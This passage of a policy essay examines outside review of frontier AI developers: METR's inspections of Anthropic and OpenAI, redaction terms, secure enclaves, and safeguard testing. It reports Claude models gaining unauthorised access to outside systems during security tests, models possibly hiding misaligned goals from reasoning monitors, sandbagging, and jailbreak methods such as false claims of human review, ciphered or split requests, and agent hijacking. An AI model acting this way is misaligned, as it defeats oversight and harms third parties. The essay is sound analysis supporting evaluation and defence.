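The fourth question had the largest effect. A model such as Opus 4 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and monitors read this text for signs of bad intentions. If the developer penalises the model for this text, the model may learn to keep bad intentions out of it while still having them. Anthropic had first indicated on the checklist that such pressure on the reasoning was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. It then revised parts of the report and later published information on the subject in the documentation for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

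This is the best available evidence that inspection can do more than confirm what a company already believes. Anthropic seems to have made an honest mistake about its training process, and a public reader could not have found it. The correction was also relevant to METR's verdict, because one significant issue in the final review is that Opus 4 might hide misaligned goals without ever writing about them, which METR thought more likely if training had put pressure on the reasoning.

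The number of issues also fell, from 17 minor and 6 significant in an earlier version of METR's review to 9 minor and 3 significant in the published version. Some of the final 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 no longer appeared. Anthropic had also addressed some issues that METR raised in conversation or in other writing. The fall shows that Anthropic improved its document and answered questions, but it does not measure how safe the model is. A company could produce a similar fall by deleting claims it could not defend.

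Under a nondisclosure agreement that bound both organisations, Anthropic had the right to review what METR wrote before publication. It asked for no changes. METR considered this arrangement reasonable, given the sensitivity of what it had seen, and had an "informal understanding" that Anthropic would only check for leaks of confidential information and would not need to approve conclusions about risk. Anthropic kept to that understanding, but the next outside reviewer should get it in writing, since a company might be much less relaxed if the reviewer disagreed with it.

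Written questions played an even larger part in the review of Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. As described earlier, METR dropped or downgraded several objections because of answers that readers cannot see. The answers also made one of Anthropic's claims look weaker. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 for the earlier model's good behaviour to count in the new model's favour. After learning privately how the scale and training had changed, and looking at its own tests, METR thought the differences might be too large for this argument to be strongly reassuring.

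### Testing the controls directly

Reviewers can also try to break the company's safeguards. According to METR's *Updates* page, a METR staff member reported in March 2026 on a three-week attack on part of the internal monitoring and security systems that Anthropic uses for AI agents, which exposed several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, where a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks testing the system that monitors for misalignment and also found new vulnerabilities.

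For a claim such as "our monitor would catch sabotage", this kind of test is better evidence than any number of interviews, because the staff who built the monitor may sincerely believe in it and still be wrong. METR found gaps both times. The test takes one person only three to six weeks. However, it covers only the part of the system that the company opens up, and the result goes out of date as soon as engineers change it.

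### Access and redaction terms since September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let stronger independent assessors examine its models and safety practices. It also signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, describes the first result, "employee-like access" for a METR team. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six people have company computers, office space and internal tools on a par with those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. It adds that staff may tell them what they would tell a colleague working on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

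The first two exceptions probably don't hinder a safety reviewer much, but the third may hinder one a lot. In the pilot, METR wanted Anthropic to confirm that the model was not doing extensive hidden computation between visible pieces of text, and the answer depends on the architecture. A reviewer who cannot look at the architecture has to accept the company's statement about it. Because architecture is also among an AI company's most valuable secrets, the developer could let one specialist check only that question on site and keep the rest confidential.

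Anthropic has built METR's access into a system with three tiers, which NDTV sets out as follows:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Named evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| Second | More information | Without approval; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can publicly challenge the redactions | None |
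| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has some reason to be strict, since a careless sentence about a pathogen could do lasting harm. But the power to withhold approval is much broader than the power to redact. The first tier would be safer for the public if Anthropic could remove hazardous details but had to let the verdict appear. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

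In the third tier, Anthropic cannot block publication and can demand redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it does not reveal the redacted content. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that all developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's terms, if it keeps to them, are clearly better than those of the pilot, where METR relied on an informal understanding.

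### A review with most of the evidence missing

METR's largest published inspection of Anthropic so far, reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), took place under different terms. It examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, from August to October. METR held about fifteen interviews, compared with the one it had completed in the pilot, and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

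METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the multiple were 1.3 or 3. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, with the aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to say that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

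Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that an account of what was driving the speed-up was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He also wrote that the assessment had begun well before the September pledge and was separate from it.

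His argument is stronger than the usual appeal to trade secrecy, because the harm would fall on the public as well as on the company. It is also convenient for Anthropic, and could justify hiding almost any effective research method. The public figures allow a partial check of METR's conclusion. Bot Mutiny reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. These figures fit METR's conclusion but would not establish it alone. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and the public depends much more heavily on METR's judgement for that claim.

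The same access let METR compare the private and public versions of Anthropic's August risk report. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

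The public sentence was defensible because 1.97 is less than 2, but it left out the uncertainty, and readers could not have known this from the sentence alone. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold. Anyone who compares a full text with its public version should therefore look for changes in confidence as well as missing passages.

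### The inquiry into the Claude incidents

METR is also investigating failures that Anthropic has already admitted. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) discloses that Claude models reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic found a fourth case after a review of 141,006 test sessions, because it had missed a set of sessions the first time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

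METR's terms of access suit that history. Anthropic promised broad access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and gave employees permission to share confidential information. If METR could read only the sessions that Anthropic had already identified, it could not find a fifth case. The first agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides must agree to extend it. Anthropic could therefore end the work early by refusing an extension if it goes badly, so a better agreement would let the investigator extend it once without the company's consent.

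The newspaper's account of the terms covers access but not redaction, which may matter more. An inquiry into incidents will turn up details about victims, security flaws and staff, and a company can find a respectable reason to redact any of these. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* confirms that the November assessment is separate from this inquiry. METR's list of posts up to 5 November, about eight weeks after the announcement, contains no findings from the inquiry.

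### When a review is compulsory

Almost everything described so far depended on a company's agreement. Section 3.6 of Anthropic's policy requires an external review only when a risk report is significantly redacted and also covers a highly capable model. The pilot report on Opus 4 would not have met the second condition, so section 3.6 would not have required the review that corrected Anthropic's account of its own training.

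The second condition covers models that have dramatically accelerated AI progress, which looks much less remote after METR's November findings than it did in 2025. The requirement still takes effect late, because a company and its reviewers need practice from early reviews before the stakes are highest. California's SB 53 does not fill the gap, since a developer can comply by disclosing that no outside evaluator took part in its risk assessments.

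Brundage and colleagues propose making such reviews routine. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous checking by a third party, with deep and secure access to non-public information, of a developer's safety and security claims and of its practices. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | What the auditor does | What can still go wrong | Rough cost |
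|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Tests one system over a few weeks, relying heavily on the company's statements | Intentional concealment, or practice that differs from the documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Gathers direct evidence over months and checks most or all aspects of the safety case | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, or sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Has full access to information about all company activities and monitors them over several years | Highly sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
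| AAL-4 | Looks for cheating by a determined and well-resourced company | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, assuming large investments that start soon. METR's pilot probably belongs at AAL-1, because it rested mainly on documents and answers from Anthropic. The eleven-week assessment comes closer to AAL-2 in its length and use of internal data, although it studied the speed of research and did not check a whole safety case.

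The levels would help readers of a partly public sketch a good deal. "External experts reviewed the restricted evidence" could mean a week of reading or a year of monitoring, and readers could tell which from a stated level. Companies might advertise the level and leave out the scope of the audit, so the developer should publish the level with a sentence on what the auditor examined.

Brundage and colleagues also propose ways to detect omissions. Auditors could sample logs at random, compare public with private documents, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. They could also track the company's use of computing power, which would reflect a large training run even if no document mentioned it. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, auditors should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

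### Whether reviewers leak

The main objection to outside inspection is that each additional reader is another way for confidential material to leak. METR is a useful test of this objection because it holds such material from several AI developers and has published both its precautions and its failures.

In a post on protecting confidential information, METR describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within METR. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". They call its maker "playful-panda lab", even when everyone in the conversation knows the company. Only people working on an evaluation can see what the model writes. New employees practise answering awkward questions in live mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

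Many of the precautions guard against ordinary carelessness. METR warns staff that a booking screen outside a meeting room may display the sensitive title of a calendar event. It also warns them against confirming that METR does not have access to a particular model, because someone who collects enough of these denials can work out which models it can access.

These rules limit what the public can learn. METR tells its staff not to make sweeping comments about companies based on non-public information, except in official communication. An employee who has seen worrying evidence can't hint at it in an interview or on social media. The more tightly a reviewer controls informal talk, the more the public needs the reviewer to have a firm right to publish officially.

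Outsiders attacked METR twice in 2026. METR (2026) reports that in March, a researcher ran AI agents on a personal cloud server that contained an API key, a credential for using AI models. A bug in the researcher's app silently disabled the login check. An attacker took the key and used it for three weeks, spending about $600,000 in credits that a developer had given METR for free. METR missed the theft because its evaluations often use models heavily and because the key had no spending limit. The key worked only for public models, and the separation between staff protected sensitive material because the researcher had no access to it.

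In May, attackers systematically probed METR's public services, apparently for money and perhaps for access to frontier models. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases. The database was meant to hold only results from non-sensitive models, but somebody had mistakenly added some sensitive model outputs. METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered this vulnerability, and thinks it highly unlikely that they took the outputs.

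That may well be right, but it is less reassuring than in the first case. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, so a capable outsider could find it. The separation also failed here, because the sensitive data was in the wrong place. METR has since put its public services on separate infrastructure, hired a security lead and increased its monitoring. It believes that nobody reached its most sensitive information, which covers matters such as architectures, training processes and internal incidents.

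AI companies sometimes lose control of restricted material themselves. Tom's Hardware attributes unauthorised access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model to a chain of breaches in third-party tools. The added risk of sharing material with one more organisation, if it is careful, should therefore be compared with the developer's existing risk of leaks. That added risk is usually worth accepting for trade secrets, but it may not be for a working attack or instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous. If it isn't, the reviewer should read the material on the developer's premises and take no copy away.

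### Secure rooms

A secure room is the oldest way to show evidence without handing it over. The developer keeps the files on a machine it controls, reviewers visit to read them, and someone checks the reviewers' notes for secrets before the notes leave the room. Brundage and colleagues also describe digital versions, in which auditors use monitored company devices. METR's team at Anthropic works similarly, with company laptops and office space.

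If reviewers read confidential files on a machine in a room the developer provides, the files never enter the reviewers' own systems, which greatly reduces the damage from attacks like those on METR. This arrangement also shows that a named person read a particular document. But the developer decides what to put in the room, so reviewers still need the power to ask for more. A developer that monitors the machine can also see which documents worried a reviewer, and might prepare its answers accordingly. Reviewers should have somewhere private to discuss their findings, and the person who checks their notes should not belong to the team under review.

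### Secure enclaves

Sometimes both sides have something to hide. The developer doesn't want to give away its model, and the testers don't want to reveal their tasks, because the developer could then train the model on them. An arrangement that protects the two sides from each other provides mutual privacy. A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer chip that even the machine's owner cannot look into, makes this possible. For Heron, it would work like this:

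1. The developer and the testers agree on a program that runs the model on the private tasks and releases only the score. Both sides read the program's code.
2. The enclave loads the program, and the chip produces a signed statement that identifies exactly which code is running. Both sides check the statement.
3. The developer sends the model and the testers send the tasks, each encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
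4. The program runs the test, releases the score and deletes everything else.

Brundage and colleagues cite a trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenMined's PySyft framework using secure enclaves on Nvidia H100 chips. So far the trial has covered only small systems that are not in commercial use.

If the chip is sound, the result proves that the agreed code produced this score from these two inputs, but not that the model in the enclave is the one customers use. The developer could submit a weaker version, so somebody has to compare the file in the enclave with the one on the company's servers. The score also doesn't show whether the test was any good. Heron's testers caught the configuration error that had cut the model off from its tools because they could see what it was doing. If the enclave had released only "0 of 40", the same error might have been mistaken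 for a good result. The agreed output should therefore include some diagnostic information, such as how often the tools failed.

### Cryptographic commitments

To make a cryptographic commitment to evidence that outsiders will inspect later, a developer publishes the file's hash, the short fingerprint described earlier. A reviewer can then check that nobody has changed the file since the hash was published.

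Publishing fingerprints is most useful together with random sampling. Suppose Heron's developer has 40 transcripts, one for each private task, and the reviewer has time to read ten. The developer publishes a fingerprint of each transcript, and the reviewer then picks ten transcripts at random. If the developer tidied up any of those ten before handing them over, the reviewer could tell because the altered transcripts would no longer match their published fingerprints.

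If the developer has misdescribed k of n transcripts and the reviewer reads m of the n, her chance of seeing at least one misdescribed transcript is 1 − C(n − k, m) / C(n, m), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 4 misdescribed transcripts among 40, a sample of 10 includes at least one about 70 per cent of the time, and a sample of 20 about 95 per cent of the time. With only one misdescribed transcript, a sample of 10 would miss it three times out of four. Sampling is therefore good for detecting widespread misreporting but can easily miss a single hidden failure, which may be what matters in a cyber inability argument.

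A commitment also can't show that the file was accurate when the developer made the fingerprint, since a false transcript has a valid fingerprint too. It doesn't cover anything the developer never committed to. If the company had kept a second testing team's runs off the list, all 40 fingerprints would still match. A reviewer would be more likely to learn about the second team by asking staff in private.

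## Drawing publishable parts out of a confidential collaboration

A reviewer who reads a company's confidential file can help that company, but other developers with the same problem learn nothing unless someone publishes part of the work. The AI Security Institute planned to extract publishable components from its sensitive collaborations. These components have to make sense to people who will never see the rest of the work.

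### Eight kinds of component

| Component | What to strip out | What a reader can still check | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument structure | Product details, real figures, any step that reveals an unusual defence | Whether the conclusion follows and which steps are missing | Whether any real system satisfies the argument |
| Threat model | Attack steps and methods that are not public | Whether it overlooks an attacker, a method or a victim | Any secret reasons for ranking one threat above another |
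| Test method | Task files, training data, working attacks | Whether the test could detect the danger | Whether the partners ran it well |
| Question list | Questions whose wording gives away a fact | Whether an important question is missing | The answers |
| Result given as a range | Names, exact scores, identifying dates | Whether it fits other published results | Small differences, and who did badly |
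| Failed approach | Who tried it, and anything that exposes a live weakness | Whether it also fails elsewhere | Whether the idea or the execution was at fault |
| Open problem | Unfixed flaws in a particular product | Whether somebody has already solved it | How far the partners got |
| General lesson | The incident behind it | Whether it holds in the reader's own work | The evidence for it |

An argument structure is usually the easiest part to release, because the partners can rebuild it around an imaginary company. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, written with Redwood Research, MATS and MIT, gives an example. A hypothetical developer pays people to attack its safeguards and estimates how much effort a criminal would need to get past them. It combines that estimate with capability tests and threat modelling in an "uplift model" to work out how many real attackers the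 extra effort would deter. If the estimated risk rises too far after release, the developer strengthens the safeguards. Critics can dispute the step from effort to deterrence without seeing any company's figures, much as they can dispute the side-claims in the cyber inability template.

OpenAI published a threat model and a test method from its work on gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and retrain. Before the release, METR reviewed OpenAI's tests of what malicious retraining could achieve and asked OpenAI to state how much computing power, expertise and data its imagined low-resource attacker would have. OpenAI added a definition to its paper. METR (2025) could then point out publicly that the definition excludes, for example, a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and releases the result for others to build on.

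*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes the method. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. For biology, it used tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web. For cyberattacks, it used capture-the-flag challenges. The retrained model still did worse than OpenAI o3, which the company had rated below its "High" danger level. Because the weights are public, other researchers can try the same thing with their own data. But a reader who suspects that OpenAI's retraining was weaker than a real attacker's would be would want the detailed description of data and tasks, which OpenAI gave to METR and other reviewers.

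Some test methods are dangerous in themselves. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an automated technique, introduced by the institute in February 2026, that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. These are attacks that work across many harmful requests. Removing the task files does little to make such a method safe, so the partners have to decide whether publishing it would help defenders more than attackers.

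Publishing a list of questions carries less risk. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* includes one that draws on the institute's tests of real systems, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Developers answer questions about what their safeguards must prevent, which safeguards they plan to use, what evidence they have, when they will reassess it, and whether all this is enough. The list discloses nothing about Claude's weaknesses. METR similarly published its assurance checklist for Anthropic without the answers. Readers learn more from a list if each question comes with a reason. For example, "Did the model's tools work throughout the test?" looks trivial to a reader who hasn't heard of a failure like Heron's. The partners should reword a question such as "Why did the second monitor fail in March?" because it reveals the failure.

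The best example of published results is UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on tests of more than 30 systems. UK AISI says it had previously shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. The report compares two unnamed systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past Model A's safeguards against biological misuse, using an attack that was already public. Getting past Model B's safeguards required a new attack and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times the effort. The comparison shows that safeguards can improve a great deal, but a hospital choosing between the two systems can't tell which one is Model A.

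Companies have little reason to publish failed approaches, although a published failure can save other teams months of work. UK AISI reports one such failure from its attempts to detect sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms. It tried monitors that read a model's answers and reasoning, and probes that read its internal activity. On small models, the probes worked well at every level of difficulty, while the monitors became less accurate as the tasks got harder. On a larger model using tools for a complex task, both became less accurate. The institute suspects that the monitors, in particular, confuse sandbagging with honest mistakes.

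Open problems are safe to publish when they concern the whole field. In August 2024, the AI Security Institute asked whether formal proofs could scale to frontier models, whether AI performance would level off before it became severely dangerous, and how much structure a safety case needs. None of these questions depends on confidential information from the institute's two unnamed partner labs. But the most useful open problem from a collaboration may be narrower, such as how to estimate the attacks a monitor misses when attackers keep adapting to it.

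### From confidential work to a public text

The partners should agree on what they will publish before the work starts, when neither side yet knows whether the findings will be embarrassing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes four levels of publication: nothing; a statement that a review took place, with the developer's name, the purpose and the dates; a summary of the findings, access, limitations and recommendations; and a detailed report. A contract could make the third level the minimum and commit the partners to publishing two components, such as a threat model and a question list, within 60 days of the end of the work. UK AISI announced a partnership with Google DeepMind in late 2025 that provides for joint publications and shared data.

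The contract should also list the grounds on which the partner may object. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to let developers redact security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or third-party information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

Collaborators should label material as they produce it, because months later they may not remember whether an idea came from a conference talk or a confidential meeting. METR (2026) puts its six confidentiality levels at the front of document and channel names, and its systems block staff from sharing a document externally unless someone has explicitly marked it. For publication, each label should also name the owner of the secret and give the reason for secrecy. Small items need their own labels, since one page of meeting notes may contain both a harmless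 idea and a secret figure.

Early in its history, Apollo Research set out a simpler system that classifies every project as Public, Private or Secret. All employees and perhaps some outsiders can see Private projects, while only selected individuals can see Secret ones. New projects start as Secret, and the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to lower the level. By default, the director decides in consultation with the people who proposed the project. Apollo reconsiders the risks at every stage and may widen the audience in small steps.

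Starting projects as Secret is sensible for an organisation that holds other companies' secrets and studies dangerous capabilities. The likely failure is that projects stay Secret through neglect, because lowering the level takes an argument and somebody's time. Apollo Research promises an active effort to publish whatever it considers safe, but its policy sets no deadlines. It would help if each label had a date after which someone must justify keeping the project Secret. Separate levels for components would also help, since a secret project can contain a harmless question list.

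When the partners write a component, they should start from public sources and add confidential facts only where the text fails without them. Suppose Heron's developer wants to warn others that a configuration error can look like inability. The writer can base the warning on a published case of the same error, without mentioning Heron's failed first round of tests. Readers can then check the case, and the developer has less text to review. The writer should still disclose that confidential work prompted the choice of example, or readers will mistake the warning for independent evidence. The choice of topic can also leak information. Readers could guess what the testers found from an article on attacks written in cipher that appears a week after a confidential test, so the partners may need to delay publication until the problem is repaired.

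The partner then checks the draft only for secrets. Each objection should identify a passage, give one of the agreed grounds and propose a replacement. Ten working days is enough for a short component, and after that the author may publish. The partner can send factual corrections separately, and the author decides whether to accept them. Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration for disputes about redactions. They also suggest that the company could write the public summary while the auditor attests that it is fair. That gives the company control over the tone, so the auditor must be free to refuse to attest.

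Finally, the author records what the partner refused, why, and which lesson the refusal affected. The public version can be as short as "The partner removed two passages for security reasons". The author should include such a statement every time, even if the partner removed nothing, because readers would otherwise draw conclusions from its absence.

### How an average can expose one company

Checking each item separately for secrets does not catch facts that readers can deduce by combining items. Suppose an inspector measures how often attacks get past the safeguards of three companies and publishes only the average, 40 per cent. Two of the companies advertise their own results, 30 and 35 per cent. The three results must add up to 3 × 40 = 120, so the third company's result is 120 − 30 − 35 = 55 per cent. An attacker can therefore work out which company to try first, even though nobody published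 the third result.

In general, if n companies have an average of m, the last company's result is nm minus the sum of the others. Each company can also subtract its own result from the total as soon as the average appears, so the one that scored 30 knows that its two competitors' results add up to 90.

The inspector could publish something less precise. The table assumes that the other two companies still advertise 30 and 35.

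| What the inspector publishes | What outsiders can work out about the third company | What honest readers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 40% | Exactly 55% | Nothing |
| Average between 35% and 45% | Between 40% and 70% | Changes of a few points from year to year |
| Average between 30% and 50% | Between 25% and 85% | Most of what the average told them |
| Median of 35% | 35% or more | How bad the worst result is |
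| "All three were below 60%" | Below 60% | What a typical result looks like |

Readers can still tell from the narrower range that the third company did worst, since even 40 is above 35. To hide that too, the range has to include an average of about 33 per cent or less. The inspector should also avoid giving the lowest and highest results, because "from 30 to 55 per cent" contains the secret number.

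A published range hides each company's result better when the average covers more companies. If the inspector gives the average of three companies as a two-point range and two of them publish their results, outsiders can work out the third to within a six-point range. With ten companies, the same two-point range leaves a 20-point range for the last company, even if the other nine publish. But the inspector must then find seven more companies, and may end up averaging systems that have little in common. Adding a random number to the average works much like a range. An error of up to 5 points in a three-company average leaves an error of up to 15 points in outsiders' estimate of the third company's result. The inspector has to disclose the size of the possible error and reuse the same random number if it republishes the result, since outsiders could average out the error if the number changed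 each time.

The inspector can avoid withholding anything from readers by getting the third company's consent to publish its result of 55 per cent. The company may reasonably refuse until it has fixed its safeguards, and the inspector could wait. If the inspector can't wait, it should assume that every company except one will eventually publish its own result. Readers could then work out the remaining result from the average, which the inspector can't take back.

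UK AISI faced a similar choice with Models A and B. Readers can try to match the pair to companies that have publicly described such tests, and the six-month gap between the releases narrows the search. But if UK AISI had left out the gap, the comparison would not show how quickly safeguards had improved.

### AISI's safeguard tests with Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2025, both companies described how AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had attacked their defences against misuse. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) lists what the testers saw in confidence, including unreleased safeguard prototypes, model versions with some guardrails removed, internal guidance on biological misuse and the private reasoning of its safety monitors. OpenAI also switched off some defences and its account-banning system.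 Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access, including details of the safeguards' architecture, a record of known vulnerabilities and live scores from its classifiers, the programs that flag harmful text.

Anthropic and OpenAI published the kinds of weakness found in their safeguards but left out the working attacks. Anthropic disclosed that an attacker could get past an early classifier entirely by falsely claiming that a human had reviewed the material. Other attacks put harmful requests into cipher or split them into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic restructured its safeguards after one universal jailbreak, because a patch would have stopped only that attack. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some of the flaws had let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation.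 In response to the reports, OpenAI changed the product, improved enforcement and trained its classifiers further.

This seems about the right level of detail. Other developers can test whether a false claim of human review works on their own classifiers, while attackers learn a technique that no longer works on Anthropic's. OpenAI gives more detail about CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, which combined two software flaws with a way of hijacking the agent and worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI reporting it.

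The companies also drew general lessons. Anthropic concluded that deeper access helps testers find more sophisticated weaknesses, and that long collaborations uncover more complex ones than single tests do. OpenAI likewise thought that ongoing collaboration could yield more than one-off tests before a release.

UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is a short statement that directs readers to the two companies' accounts and confirms that AISI received non-public tools and safeguard details. OpenAI, rather than AISI, reports that AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. NIST, the American standards agency to which CAISI belongs, also credits the work with concrete security improvements, but it was one of the partners. AISI would have done better to publish its own summary, since the company under test should not be the main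 source for the testers' conclusions.

These were tests of safeguards, but AISI's 2024 promise was about safety case sketches. In UK AISI's list of posts up to 26 October 2026, the latest one tagged "Safety Cases" is from February 2025, although related work appears under other tags. None of the listed posts announces components from the sketches that AISI began with the two unnamed labs, so outsiders can't tell whether those collaborations produced anything publishable.

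### METR's gpt-oss review

METR published its own account of its gpt-oss review, and OpenAI published its responses, so readers can compare the two. OpenAI confidentially showed METR an early draft of its paper, the detailed description of the retraining data and tasks, and transcripts from a retrained version of another model, o4-mini. OpenAI limited METR's recommendations to those that were relevant to catastrophic risk, concerned additional tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous capabilities, and were feasible within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

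METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether models can find errors in laboratory procedures. ProtocolQA mattered because OpenAI o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated the models' performance, and OpenAI retested all the models on a corrected version.

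An appendix to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss lists outside reviewers' recommendations and explains why OpenAI rejected some of them. For example, OpenAI declined to score every test by the best of several attempts because it expected little extra gain. Across all reviewers, the appendix has ten entries for advice OpenAI adopted and three for advice it rejected. METR alone made 17 recommendations, so OpenAI must have merged some or left some out.

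The two organisations also disagree about the result, and without METR's account readers would have known only OpenAI's version. According to METR, the model card indicates that OpenAI adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, but METR's own table adds up to eight. The difference may come from an urgent recommendation that OpenAI publish clear criteria for when a model reaches its "High" danger level. OpenAI says it clarified the criteria, while METR counts the recommendation as only partially addressed. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or the procedure for registering them.

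METR's nondisclosure agreement required it to submit its text to OpenAI for "review and approval", which gave OpenAI more power than a check for secrets would have. METR changed none of its conclusions, but it removed one reference to differences between the draft paper and the published one at the request of OpenAI, which considers the content of drafts confidential. The reference was in the passage about the missing criteria, the most contentious part of the review, and only someone who had seen the draft could have made the comparison. METR disclosed the deletion, its subject and OpenAI's reason in a footnote, which is a good model for recording a refusal.

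### Judging the collaboration

Four criteria help outsiders judge whether a confidential collaboration produced enough for the public.

The partners can show how much of the argument became public by counting the claims in the private sketch and publishing how many now have public reasoning and how many have public evidence. They can give separate counts for the claims that the conclusion depends on. For gpt-oss, readers can see all six urgent recommendations and what OpenAI did about each, but for the other 11 they can see mostly just totals. The accounts of AISI's safeguard tests contain useful findings but no argument that the safeguards are good enough.

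The clearest signs that outsiders have reused or refuted a component are another developer running the test or a critic naming a step that fails. Citations are weaker evidence, because authors cite papers they have not tested. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* shows that outsiders can find substantive new problems when the public text is specific. If a component is too vague to refute, the partners have not released much.

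One publishable detail is whether the partner changed anything, and Anthropic's new safeguard architecture and OpenAI's rerun tests both count. Measurements from before and after would be better than a list of fixes, since a company may have planned some of the fixes already. AISI's comparison of 10 minutes with seven hours is the right kind of measurement, but readers can't link it to a particular collaboration because the models aren't named.

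Some of the published lessons are unfavourable, including METR's complaint about the missing criteria and UK AISI's finding that it could break the safeguards of every system it had tested. The companies' accounts of the safeguard work are more reassuring, because they report a fix for most of the weaknesses they describe. However, Anthropic mentions a recent universal jailbreak that it was still using to improve its safeguards, and OpenAI does not claim to have resolved every report. If every published lesson comes with a fix, readers should suspect that the partners left out the weaknesses they had not fixed.

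A collaboration that led to major repairs without publishing anything may have protected millions of users, but it didn't help other developers deal with the same weakness. AISI is a public body that set out to publish components, so it should not count repairs alone as success.

### Whether readers must take lessons on trust

A sceptic could say that a lesson published without its evidence is only the partners' opinion, and that the partners choose which opinions to publish. This objection is serious for results and general lessons. Readers can't tell from Anthropic's account how many more weaknesses the testers found because they had deeper access, and the conclusion that it helped suits AISI, which wants access. Even honest partners will tend to remember the lessons that worked out well.

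The objection is much weaker for the other components. Readers can judge an argument structure, a threat model or a question list on its merits, whoever wrote it. Many lessons also suggest a test. A developer that hears about false claims of human review can spend an afternoon trying the trick on its own system instead of taking Anthropic's word for it, and it loses little if the trick fails.

The partners can reduce the selection problem by publishing a count, such as "We wrote down 14 lessons, published six, and withheld five for security and three as trade secrets." An outside reviewer who has read all 14 can attest that the six are a fair sample. Readers would still have to trust the reviewer, but they would know how many lessons were withheld and why.

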